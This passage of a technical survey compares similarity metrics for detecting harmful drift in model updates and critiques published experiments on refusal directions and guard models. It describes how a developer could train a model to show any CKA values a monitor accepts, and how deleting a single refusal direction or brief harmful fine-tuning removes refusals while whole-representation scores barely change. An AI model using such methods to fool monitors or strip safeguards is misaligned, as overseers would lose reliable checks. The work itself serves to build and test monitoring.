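Klabunde and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found little work on how distances between representations relate to function. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) then tested 24 measures on 14 kinds of network for text, images and graphs (data made of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

Two of the benchmark's six tests concern outputs. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs. They correlated each measure with the difference in accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two models chose different answers, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the probabilities the models assign. The other tests check, for instance, whether a measure can separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones.

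These are the correlations for BERT models that classify film reviews. Positive values mean that the measure changed in the right direction.

| Measure | Difference in accuracy | Divergence of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank similarity | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| RDM correlation | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.33 | −0.32 |

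Jaccard similarity is the share of each input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common, and rank similarity also accounts for the neighbours' order. CKA and Procrustes followed the divergence moderately well but not the difference in accuracy, so judging a metric, like judging a single alarm, depends on which functional change the operator chooses. On both tests, projection-weighted CCA tended to put pairs of models further apart when their outputs were more similar.

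Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes ranked in the top half for all three. These later tests support Procrustes's reputation for consistency but not the 2021 ranking, because CKA ranked above Procrustes for language models. Procrustes also raised false alarms on language models in results from 2026.

Small choices in preparing the data can matter as much as the choice of metric. ReSi includes two Procrustes distances that differ only in whether the analyst first divides each matrix by its norm. For one graph network, the correlation with output divergence was 0.63 with this step and −0.18 without it.

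All these rankings come from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The largest language model in ReSi has 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it to classify text. They also compared models trained from different seeds rather than one model before and after an update. Neither benchmark measured refusals or a safety monitor's flag rate. The rankings can suggest which metrics to try, but an operator still has to test those metrics on the deployed model.

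### Large scores without functional change

CKA can be badly wrong even when a metric's average correlation with function looks acceptable. Suppose an update moves some prompts' activations by the same vector and leaves the rest in place. If the next layer's weights are all perpendicular to that vector, the layer's output doesn't change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that as the shift grows, CKA between the old and new activations approaches

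ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖*m*‖²/*L* · √*D*

Here ρ is the share of prompts that stay in place, *m* is their average activation and *L* is the average squared length of all the old activations, after centring. *D* estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy.

If a single prompt of typical length moves, the limit is about √*D*/(*n* − 1). With 300 reference prompts and a *D* of 25, that is 0.017, so one outlier could lower CKA from 1 to almost 0. The normalised Procrustes distance has the same weakness. In this example its square would approach 1.88, out of a maximum of 2. Operators can guard against this by checking each prompt's displacement before trusting the overall score.

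Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect using an image classifier's activations for 10,000 images. Moving the activations for a single image lowered CKA only when they moved very far. Moving the activations for a whole class in a direction that kept the classes separate quickly brought CKA close to 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both the old and the new activations with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

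They also retrained a classifier to change its CKA values on purpose. The training objective kept the classifier's outputs close to the original ones while pushing the CKA between its layers towards chosen targets. Accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to 85.5 per cent when they raised CKA between all the layers, and to 85.4 per cent when they lowered it. They could even make the grid of CKA values form a picture of a Christmas tree with hardly any loss of accuracy.

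This experiment compared layers within one network rather than an old model with a new one, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same answers. Producing the changes also took deliberate effort, and Davari and colleagues note that such changes may never arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, as with many models downloaded from the internet. A developer could probably train a model to produce whatever CKA values a monitor is set to accept.

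### High similarity without the needed information

High similarity scores can also be misleading. Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it to be as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains. They then tested whether a classifier could read task information, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion, from the adjusted noise. For one dataset, the classifier did worse than on the real recordings even when the CKA similarity score was close to its maximum.

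The similarity score needed to recover most of the task information also varied with the dataset. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a Procrustes similarity above 0.5 was enough in one set of recordings, but another required more than 0.8. A drift threshold that works for one model or layer may therefore be wrong for another. When Cloos and colleagues optimised both scores together, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. These are extreme cases, because ordinary updates do not optimise a similarity score. They also come from brain recordings rather than language models.

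### Measures based on prediction

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) compares two models' representations by what a readout could predict from them, rather than by their shape. For each model, it fits a ridge regression, a linear readout with a penalty λ on the size of its weights. The GULP distance is the largest typical difference between the two readouts' predictions, over all targets of limited size. A formula gives this distance directly from the activations, so an analyst doesn't have to list the targets.

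With λ at 0, GULP is equivalent to CCA, and with a large λ it behaves much like CKA. Harvey and colleagues show that GULP combines CKA's penalty on the readout's weights with CCA's penalty on the size of its predictions. They also show how to compute the agreement on the worst possible target. This worst-case measure might suit a safety monitor better than an average, although they didn't test it as an alarm.

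Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image models. They gave each image a random number as its label, fitted ridge regressions to each model's activations and compared the predictions. For every ridge penalty λ they tried, GULP with the same λ tracked the differences in prediction better than CKA or CCA did. When they switched to logistic regression, GULP did no better than the older metrics. This limits its use for safety, because many probes are logistic classifiers.

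The choice of λ is also a problem. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated three of the 2021 benchmark tests, a large λ worked best for tracking probe accuracy across layers and seeds, but a small λ worked best for accuracy on trick sentences. To choose λ, an operator would have to know in advance which kind of change to expect. In ReSi's tests on BERT, GULP's correlations were −0.36 with the difference in accuracy and −0.30 with output divergence. These are close to the correlations for projection-weighted CCA, as expected if λ was very small.

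A small λ also weakens the guarantee of accuracy for small samples. The proven upper bound on GULP's estimation error grows with 1/λ³, which is a million when λ is 0.01. In practice the estimates converged much faster than the bound suggests, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues used 10,000 images for their main comparisons, far more than the few hundred prompts in a typical drift check.

### Usable information

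*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, January 2026) gives a more general account. It defines usable information relative to a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information in a representation is how much it lets the best predictor in that family reduce its loss, compared with a predictor that receives no input, so information that only a more complex predictor could extract doesn't count.

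One way to compare two representations is to choose a family of maps, find the one that best reconstructs the first representation from the second, and compute the share of variance it explains. The same is done in the opposite direction, and the lower score is kept. If the family contains only rotations, this is a Procrustes comparison. Adding maps to the family can raise the score but never lower it, so two representations can look different when only rotations are allowed and identical when any linear map is allowed.

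Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations can each be reconstructed perfectly from the other, they support the same performance on every task whose answer depends only on the input. The reverse is false, because two models can solve a task equally well while keeping different irrelevant details.

Almudévar and Ortega checked this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. They tested function by stitching, which feeds one model's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of another and measures how much accuracy remains. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the chance of keeping more than 95 per cent of the accuracy, but many pairs with low scores also stitched well. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise found that CKA can differ considerably from stitching results on image classifiers. Almudévar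 and Ortega did not test transformers, so whether the pattern holds for language models is an open question.

The measures therefore offer different guarantees, for different readouts:

| Measure | What it guarantees | Readouts covered |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Average agreement over random targets | Linear, refitted to each model, with a penalty on weights |
| CCA | Average agreement over random targets | Linear, refitted to each model, with a penalty on the size of predictions |
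| GULP | A limit on the difference in predictions for any target of bounded size | Ridge regression with the chosen λ, refitted to each model |
| Procrustes | A small distance means a small average difference in predictions | Linear, refitted to each model, with a penalty that matches how the analyst scaled the data |
| Usable information | Perfect reconstruction in both directions means equal performance on every task | The old readout, after a fitted map from the chosen family |

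None of these guarantees covers a frozen probe, which gets neither a new readout nor a fitted map.

Raw distance limits how much a frozen linear probe's output can change. If a prompt's activation moves by a distance *r*, the probe's score *w·x + b* changes by at most ‖*w*‖ times *r*. The probe's decision on that prompt therefore can't change unless the activation moves at least as far as its original distance from the decision boundary, which is |*w·x + b*|/‖*w*‖ for a threshold of 0. An operator can rule out a changed decision for any reference prompt whose activation moved less than this. For prompts that moved further, distance alone doesn't show whether the decision changed.

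## Why do rigid metrics raise false alarms?

Procrustes distance gave consistent results in the benchmarks of 2021 and 2024, but it raised many false alarms in a later test. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) made small random changes to language models and set the alarm threshold at 5 per cent drift for every metric. A case counted as stable if the model's accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. Procrustes raised an alarm in 44 per cent of the stable cases, while CKA and a score that Raju calls Shesha each did so in 7.3 per cent.

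Procrustes is a rigid metric because it realigns representations only by rotation or reflection. Raju concludes that it is too sensitive for routine monitoring, but most of the gap between it and other metrics probably comes from applying one threshold to scores on different scales.

### Raju's experiments

The Shesha drift score is one minus the Spearman correlation between the old and new models' RDMs, which are computed with cosine distances. CKA drift is one minus CKA, with a correction for small samples. Procrustes drift is one minus a "Procrustes similarity" whose formula the paper does not give.

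Raju averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens and scaled each resulting vector to length 1. All three scores would therefore miss an update that changed only the lengths of the averaged vectors.

| Models | Change | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, 0.14 to 7 billion parameters | Instruction tuning | Drift |
| 26 sentence-embedding models | Random noise in the weights | Drift and accuracy |
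| 16 language models | Random noise, quantisation, LoRA | Drift |
| 15 of the same 16 language models | Random noise, quantisation, LoRA | Drift and accuracy |

A sentence-embedding model turns a sentence into one vector, for use in search or classification. Raju describes the noise procedure more fully in the first version of *Geometric Stability*, which reported the same drift experiments. Raju added random noise to each weight matrix. The spread of the noise was a fraction of the spread of the weights, and this fraction, the noise level, rose from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01. At each level, Raju ran 800 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested how well a classifier could tell from the vectors whether each sentence was positive or negative.

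In the LoRA experiments, Raju filled both thin matrices of each adapter with random numbers instead of training them. Their width varied from 1 to 64, and the scale of one matrix varied from 0.001 to 0.1. The experiments therefore show how the metrics respond to random low-rank changes, which may differ from the changes a developer's fine-tuning would make.

The paper's main text gives false alarm rates of 44 per cent for Procrustes and 7.3 per cent for Shesha, but a figure caption gives 38.7 and 6.5 per cent. The caption's rates are for 124 stable LoRA cases, which works out to 48 and 8 false alarms. The same counts out of 109 cases would give 44.0 and 7.3 per cent, so the two pairs of rates may differ only in their denominator, though Raju does not explain the difference. Either way, Procrustes raised six times as many false alarms as Shesha.

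### Small errors in many directions

Raju attributes the false alarms to low-variance directions, along which activations differ little from prompt to prompt. A small random change to the weights adds small errors in thousands of these directions. No rotation can cancel all of them, so they accumulate in the Procrustes distance.

Suppose the activations have a total norm of 1, and an update adds an error of 0.001 in each of 1,000 perpendicular directions. A rigid metric combines these errors into a total distance of 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.032, which is 32 times the error in any one direction. CKA gives most of its weight to a few high-variance directions, so these errors barely change its score. Shesha uses only the order of the distances between prompts, which small errors rarely change.

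The claim about CKA has some support. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju left the directions that account for 90 per cent of the variance unchanged and added noise only to the remaining, low-variance directions. CKA stayed above 0.999 when the noise was small. The claim about Procrustes could be tested directly by measuring how much of the Procrustes distance lies in the low-variance directions, or by removing those directions and counting the false alarms again. Raju reports neither test in *The Geometric Canary*.

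### One threshold on different scales

Raju's averages for the 26 embedding models closely follow the growth rates that the formulas predict for small random noise. Up to a noise level of 0.10, Procrustes drift is about 1.5 times the noise level, while CKA drift and Shesha drift are about 4 and 5 times the square of the noise level. A 5 per cent threshold is therefore far stricter for Procrustes than for the other two.

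The last column of this table squares Raju's average Procrustes scores.

| Noise level | Accuracy loss | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes | Procrustes squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| 0.07 | 0.1% | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.024 |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.232 | 0.054 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 | 0.099 |

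The Procrustes distance passes the alarm threshold of 0.05 by noise level 0.04, before the models have lost any accuracy on average. Shesha passes it at noise level 0.10 and CKA at about 0.11. The squared Procrustes distance passes it only near 0.15, when accuracy has already fallen by more than 1 per cent. Squaring the distance neither adds nor removes information, but it moves the Procrustes alarm from first to last.

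This calculation uses averages, so individual models would differ. The average of the squares is at least as large as the square of the average, so the true squared score would pass the threshold somewhat earlier. The calculation cannot reproduce the 44 per cent, which comes from the LoRA cases, but it shows that the choice of scale alone can produce a gap of this kind.

The reverse conversion, taking the square root of CKA drift, would make CKA look like the oversensitive metric. The square root would pass 0.05 at a noise level of about 0.03, slightly before Procrustes does.

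Changing the threshold can also change the order in which the metrics raise an alarm. At 5 per cent, Procrustes is first, then Shesha, then CKA. At 70 per cent, Shesha is first, at a noise level of about 0.40, followed by CKA at about 0.43 and Procrustes at about 0.48.

The same problem affects the comparison at the smallest LoRA change. Accuracy changed by only about 0.08 per cent, while Procrustes registered 1.50 per cent drift and Shesha 0.04 per cent, a difference Raju describes as a 37-fold inflation. Squaring the Procrustes score gives about 0.02 per cent, half of Shesha's score.

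Quantisation gives another example. These are the average drift scores for the 16 language models, compared with the same models at 16-bit precision:

| Precision | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2.1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 4-bit | 6.2% | 4.2% | 9.7% |

Raju found little loss of function from quantisation. At a 5 per cent threshold, the average Procrustes score would raise a false alarm at both precisions, but the average Shesha score would also raise one at 4-bit. The main text gives lower Shesha scores, 0.74 and 3.6 per cent, without reconciling them with these averages. Raju suggests that Procrustes may be responding to rigid rotations, but a correctly computed Procrustes distance is unaffected by them.

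### Which Procrustes formula?

The scale argument depends on whether Raju squared the distance. The paper describes Procrustes as minimising an unsquared distance, and in the embedding experiment the distance grew steadily with noise, which fits that description. Ding and colleagues did square it, and the "Procrustes distance" in cblearn, a Python library, is a sum of squared differences.

Raju also published a Python package, Shesha, with its own Procrustes function. According to Shesha's *Changelog* (2026), the package's functions come from the experiment code for *Geometric Stability*. But this function cannot have produced the published scores. It divides both matrices by their norms, averages the squared differences over all *n* × *d* entries and halves the result, so the drift cannot exceed 2/(*n* × *d*). With 800 sentences and 768 coordinates, the maximum is about 0.000003.

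With a 5 per cent threshold, this function would never raise an alarm, whatever happened to the model. Yet Shesha's *Similarity Metrics*, a user guide for the package, reports about six times as many false alarms from Procrustes in stable conditions.

The function also rotates the wrong matrix. It uses a routine from SciPy, a standard scientific library, to find the rotation R that brings XR closest to Y. It should then compare XR with Y, but it compares X with YR, which applies the rotation a second time instead of undoing it. In the earlier example of four points rotated by 90 degrees, the correct distance is 0. The function would rotate the points by another 90 degrees, putting each opposite its starting position, and the distance before averaging would be the largest possible. If the experiments used the same code for this step, some of Procrustes's false alarms came from this error.

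The scores for the 23 pairs of models suggest that the experiments also mixed scales. In all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters, Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift. In all 12 pairs with 1.5 billion or more, it is higher. Shesha and CKA show no such break. The two Llama pairs make the jump easy to see:

| Pair | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version | 34.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
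| Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version | 33.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% |

A change of formula would explain nearly all of this if the scores for the smaller models were half the squared distance and those for the larger models were half the unsquared distance. The larger Llama pair's distance would then be 0.276, and half its square would be 0.038, or 3.8 per cent, close to the smaller pair's 4.2 per cent.

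The same conversion works for most of the other pairs. In the smaller models, Procrustes drift is 0.59 to 0.78 times CKA drift. After conversion, the ratio is 0.56 to 0.80 in 11 of the 12 pairs of larger models and 2.0 in the other, Qwen2-1.5B.

This is an inference from published averages, and another difference in how Raju ran the larger models might explain the jump. But the LoRA cases also came from models on both sides of the divide. If their scales were mixed too, a single Procrustes threshold would have been too strict for some models and too lax for others.

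### Comparing at equal false-positive rates

The scale problem disappears if each metric gets its own threshold, chosen so that all of them raise false alarms equally often. In Raju's comparison of the LoRA cases at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, Shesha detected 90.2 per cent of the damaged cases and Procrustes detected 85.4 per cent. Squaring one metric's scores would not change these detection rates, so they are better evidence for Shesha than the 44 per cent figure.

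Shesha's advantage is much smaller than six-fold, though. It missed about 10 per cent of the damaged cases, compared with about 15 per cent for Procrustes. Both percentages fit a total of 41 damaged cases, of which Shesha detected 37 and Procrustes 35. If that was the total, the difference is only two cases, which could easily be chance. The thresholds are also uncertain, because 5 per cent of 124 stable cases is only about six. The cases are not independent either, since each of the 15 models supplied several.

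The metrics had nearly the same AUROC, at 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. Out of every thousand pairs of one damaged and one stable case, Shesha ranked about two more in the right order than Procrustes did.

The rank correlations with accuracy loss are also close:

| Models | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 embedding models | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| 15 language models | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 |

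Raju acknowledges that the metrics predict the loss of accuracy about equally well, but argues that they differ in when and how reliably they detect it. However, when an alarm goes off depends on the threshold the operator sets. The only evidence that Procrustes is intrinsically less reliable is the small difference in detection at the matched rate.

### Which cases counted as stable?

Any metric that rises with damage was likely to correlate strongly with the loss of accuracy in these experiments, because a single setting, the amount of random damage, determined both the drift and the loss. Real updates differ in kind as well as in size, and the correlations were much weaker when Ding and colleagues compared separately fine-tuned copies of BERT.

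Raju also defines function narrowly, as a classifier's accuracy on film reviews. The experiments did not test refusals, written answers or a safety monitor's flag rate. In the embedding experiment, a loss of 1 per cent is eight of 800 sentences, so chance could put a borderline case on either side of the limit.

The classifier could also adapt to the damage, which a frozen probe in deployment cannot do, because Raju fitted it to the damaged model's own vectors. Raju used five-fold cross-validation, which fits a classifier to four-fifths of the sentences and tests it on the rest, five times over. Some of the alarms that Raju counted as false might therefore have been correct for an operator who relies on a frozen probe.

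Raju also argues that Shesha gives earlier warning than CKA. In the noise experiment, Shesha passed 5 per cent before CKA in 19 of the 26 embedding models and tied with it in the other seven. On average, Shesha passed that threshold at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Procrustes passed it even earlier, at 0.040, but Raju treats this as a sign of oversensitivity.

In both an early warning and a false alarm, the score passes the threshold while accuracy is still almost intact. The difference is whether accuracy falls later. Raju kept adding noise until the models lost accuracy, so a real loss eventually followed every alarm. An operator who checks a single update doesn't have this series of increasing changes. If the update is harmless and final, an alarm about it is false.

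How much earlier Shesha raises an alarm than CKA also depends on the threshold. At noise level 0.10, the average Shesha score is 0.054 and the average CKA drift is 0.039. Lowering CKA's threshold from 0.05 to about 0.036 would make both averages cross their thresholds at about the same noise level.

### Rotation does not explain Shesha's sensitivity

Raju argues that Shesha detects changes that CKA and Procrustes miss because, unlike them, it responds to rotations. The drift score does not respond to rotations either.

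This is true of feature-split stability, a different score with the same name. It measures how closely random halves of one model's coordinates agree, averaged over 30 splits.

The drift experiments used RDMs computed from all the coordinates. Raju states in a later version of *Geometric Stability* that rotation leaves such RDMs unchanged, so a pure rotation has a drift score of 0. Shesha's *Drift Metrics* also separates drift, which compares two representations, from feature-split stability, which is computed from one.

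Shesha's sensitivity must therefore have another source. The most likely explanation is that ranking the distances lets every pair of prompts affect the score, while CKA depends mostly on a few high-variance directions. The experiments don't show whether feature-split stability would detect drift at all.

*The Geometric Canary* also tests whether feature-split stability predicts how well a model responds to steering. Raju added multiples of a classifier's weight vector to sentence embeddings and measured how far this could lower the classifier's accuracy. On artificially generated sentences, feature-split stability had a rank correlation of 0.77 with this effect across 69 models. On real film reviews, the correlation fell to 0.10 across 35 models. A supervised version of Shesha, which compares the RDM with the correct labels, reached 0.96 on the same reviews. So a geometric score computed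 without task labels can predict the response to steering well on artificial data but poorly on real text.

### Twice as much drift after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests. Across the 23 pairs, the average drift was 25.1 per cent by Shesha and 12.9 per cent by CKA. Raju takes this nearly twofold difference as evidence that Shesha is the more sensitive detector.

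A detector improves when it separates the scores for harmful updates more clearly from the scores for harmless ones. Larger scores alone are not enough, since an analyst could double every CKA score and match Shesha's average without detecting any more problems. Raju did not measure what the 23 models could do before and after tuning, so this experiment cannot show whether Shesha is the better detector. Instruction tuning is also supposed to change a model's behaviour, so a high score might reflect an improvement, some damage or both.

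Shesha also gives higher readings than CKA when the changes to a model are random. For an untrained LoRA adapter of width 8 and scale 0.01, the average drift was 2.9 per cent on Shesha and 1.5 per cent on CKA, a ratio of nearly two. For the language models at noise level 0.10, the ratio was 1.6. Most of the twofold difference between the scores after instruction tuning therefore seems to come from how they are scaled.

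The Llama pairs are harder to explain this way. Their average drift was 34.0 per cent by Shesha and 6.5 per cent by CKA, a ratio of 5.2, while the ratio for the BLOOM family was only 1.1. Instruction tuning may have reordered many of the distances between prompts in Llama while hardly affecting the directions that dominate CKA. An operator might well want to know about such a change, but Raju did not test whether it affected anything the models do.

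The ratio also varied with the kind of prompt, from 1.4 for instructions to 2.4 for factual statements. Raju suggests that instruction tuning reorganises a model more broadly for inputs unlike its training examples. However, a high ratio could come from a low CKA score as easily as from a high Shesha score.

Even the size of the drift is hard to interpret, because the two models in a pair may have processed different text. Raju wrapped the prompts in a chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, wherever a model came with one. Base models often don't have a template, so part of the measured drift could come from the difference in inputs.

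Second, one of the 23 pairs involves no instruction tuning. It compares Pythia-1B with a second base model that its developers trained separately on the same data with duplicates removed. Shesha gave this pair a drift of 10.6 per cent, lower than for 21 of the other 22 pairs, so a low score did not mean that one model was a lightly modified copy of the other.

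## Can drift be measured only along the directions that matter?

Adding up small errors over thousands of directions can cause false alarms. Monitoring can also miss a harmful change, because an update can remove a safeguard by changing a single direction while the similarity of the whole representation barely changes.

### One direction among thousands

The best-known example is refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream governs refusal in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting this direction from the activations nearly eliminates refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it induces refusals, according to the summary in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduced the result. Deleting the direction at every layer reduced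 refusal rates from 92–99 per cent to 2–6 per cent, while deleting a random direction had no effect.

Suppose the refusal direction accounts for 1 per cent of the variance across the reference prompts, and the other 99 per cent is spread evenly over 20 directions. Deleting the refusal direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.999. The Procrustes distance rises to 0.10, but harmless noise could also produce that value. If the reference prompts are all harmless, the direction's share of the variance may be even smaller, because such prompts give the model little reason to refuse.

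Fine-tuning rarely deletes a direction so cleanly, but it can have a similar effect on behaviour. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), five models opened their answers with a refusal with probabilities of 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful prompts activated the model's refusal directions less, and attacks succeeded more often. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The weights moved steadily along directions associated with unsafe behaviour, and the model's safety score fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0.

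### Projecting the change onto a subspace

The obvious remedy is to measure drift only along the directions that a safeguard depends on:

1. Choose two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as harmful and harmless requests, and run both through the old model.
2. Take the difference in means between the two sets, which gives a single direction. A singular value decomposition, which finds a matrix's main directions, can supply several perpendicular ones. Together they span a subspace, and they form the columns of a matrix U.
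3. Run the same prompts through the new model, and subtract each prompt's old activation from its new one.
4. Project these differences onto the subspace, and compare the length of the projection with the length of the whole change.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, define two scores this way. With *h*₀(*x*) as the old activation for prompt *x* and *h*(*x*) as the new one,

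safety drift = average over *x* of ‖Uᵀ(*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*))‖

drift ratio = safety drift / (average over *x* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If an activation moves by (3, 4) and only the first coordinate matters for safety, the safety drift is 3, the total change is 5 and the drift ratio is 0.6. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri use a ratio of the same form to measure how far each training step pushes into the refusal subspace.

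Neither score is enough alone. A negligible change that lies entirely inside the subspace has a ratio of nearly 1, and a dangerous one can have a low ratio if the update also shifts representations along many harmless directions. Both scores also discard the sign of a shift, so one that strengthens refusal counts the same as one that weakens it.

The choice of subspace matters as well. Hossain and colleagues used 32 directions, found from 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones. They decomposed a matrix that combined the variation among the harmful prompts, the variation among the harmless prompts, and many scaled-up copies of the difference between the two averages. Only the last part separates harmful from harmless, and it contributes a single direction. The other 31 mostly reflect how prompts differ within each group, for instance by topic. With so few distinct prompts,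 the matrix has at most 57 independent directions, so the "safety subspace" contains more than half of them, including the strongest. It therefore describes how these prompts vary in general more than it describes what the safeguard uses.

### A test on three guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen prompts before they reach another model. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three of them, Granite Guardian, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They trained 4-bit versions of the models with rank-8 LoRA for three passes through the data, then repeated the training with a defence that penalises movement inside the safety subspace.

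These are the results at the last layer, in order of how many refusals each version lost:

| Model | Training | Refusal rate | Safety drift | Drift ratio | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Plain | 85% → 0% | 48.64 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | Plain | 35% → 5% | 17.21 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | With defence | 35% → 20% | 17.17 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Granite Guardian | With defence | 85% → 75% | 30.44 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
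| LlamaGuard | Plain | 5% → 15% | 45.99 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| LlamaGuard | With defence | 5% → 25% | 38.00 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Safety drift did not predict lost refusals. The rank correlation between the two is about zero over all six rows. Under plain fine-tuning, WildGuard drifted least but lost most of its refusals, while LlamaGuard drifted almost as far as Granite Guardian and refused more often than before.

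Hossain and colleagues conclude that operators should monitor CKA and the Fisher score, which divides the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by the spread within each group. Their results give this advice limited support. After plain fine-tuning, WildGuard refused less often and LlamaGuard refused more often, yet CKA was 0.83 for both. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, even though its refusals collapsed.

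The drift ratio, which the paper groups with the measures that failed, puts all six rows in the right order. This is worth following up, but it's weak evidence. The defence penalises movement in the subspace, so it was likely to lower the ratio, and one place in the order depends on a difference of 0.01. The refusal rates also come from only 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall from 35 to 5 per cent means it went from seven refusals to one. Searching for refusal keywords is also an odd way to test a classifier. The original LlamaGuard "refused" only one prompt in 20, and 90 per cent of its outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance. A larger test on four benchmarks confirms that WildGuard got worse, with the share of successful attacks rising from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent.

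After plain fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's CKA, Fisher score, distance between its two group averages and cosine between its old and new activations were all 0.00, and none of its outputs was a recognisable refusal or a harmful answer. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as the destruction of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. The result needs a separate check, because a numerical fault that made the last layer return zeros for every prompt would produce the same figures. The guard no longer works in either case, but a single ordinary test question would have revealed that.

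### When the direction itself moves

The new model may not use the subspace taken from the old one. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) re-estimated the refusal direction during the instruction tuning of three language models and found that it drifted in all of them, especially early in training. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) extracted a new direction after adversarial fine-tuning, and adding this direction still made the model refuse harmless requests. The refusal mechanism can therefore survive along a new direction while a monitor that tracks only the old one records a loss.

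Asif and Mohammadi Amiri recommend measuring both. The operator projects new activations onto the old subspace B₀, then estimates a new subspace Bₜ from the updated model and computes

subspace drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\* / *k*

where *k* is the number of directions and ‖·‖\* is again the nuclear norm. The result is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular.

However, rotation of the refusal direction is a poor guide to damage in published fine-tunes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 20 of them with their instruction-tuned originals, measuring the cosine between the old and new refusal directions and the average loss across safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless prompts, and general ability. The rank correlation between the cosine and the loss was no stronger than about 0.3. A coding version of Qwen3-1.7B lost 13 points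 on safety with its refusal direction almost unchanged, while a coding version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 3 points with a cosine of only 0.41.

Some of this weakness comes from how the direction is measured. For several models, Han and Takahashi could shift the cosine by about 0.5 by reading a different layer or averaging over different tokens, with no change in the model's behaviour. One jailbroken model had a cosine of 1.00 because they measured the direction at layer 28, while the model's adapter changed only layers 48 to 63.

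The refusal direction can rotate while a model becomes harder to misuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row and tried two ways of preserving safety. The first mixed in examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The second kept the model's token scores close to the original's on the same examples. On Mistral, the first method rotated the refusal direction more, yet it cut the attack success rate by 51.1 percentage points compared with the original model, while the second cut it by 5.4. The first method also made the model refuse 53.4 points more of the harmless requests in a difficult test set. An alarm triggered by rotation would have correctly signalled a change in behaviour, but an operator who took it to mean that the model had become easier to misuse would have been wrong.

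### Changes in character

The same technique can track broader traits. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and contrasted the activations to get a vector for the trait. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using the vector to screen training data by flagging examples whose activations lie unusually far along it.

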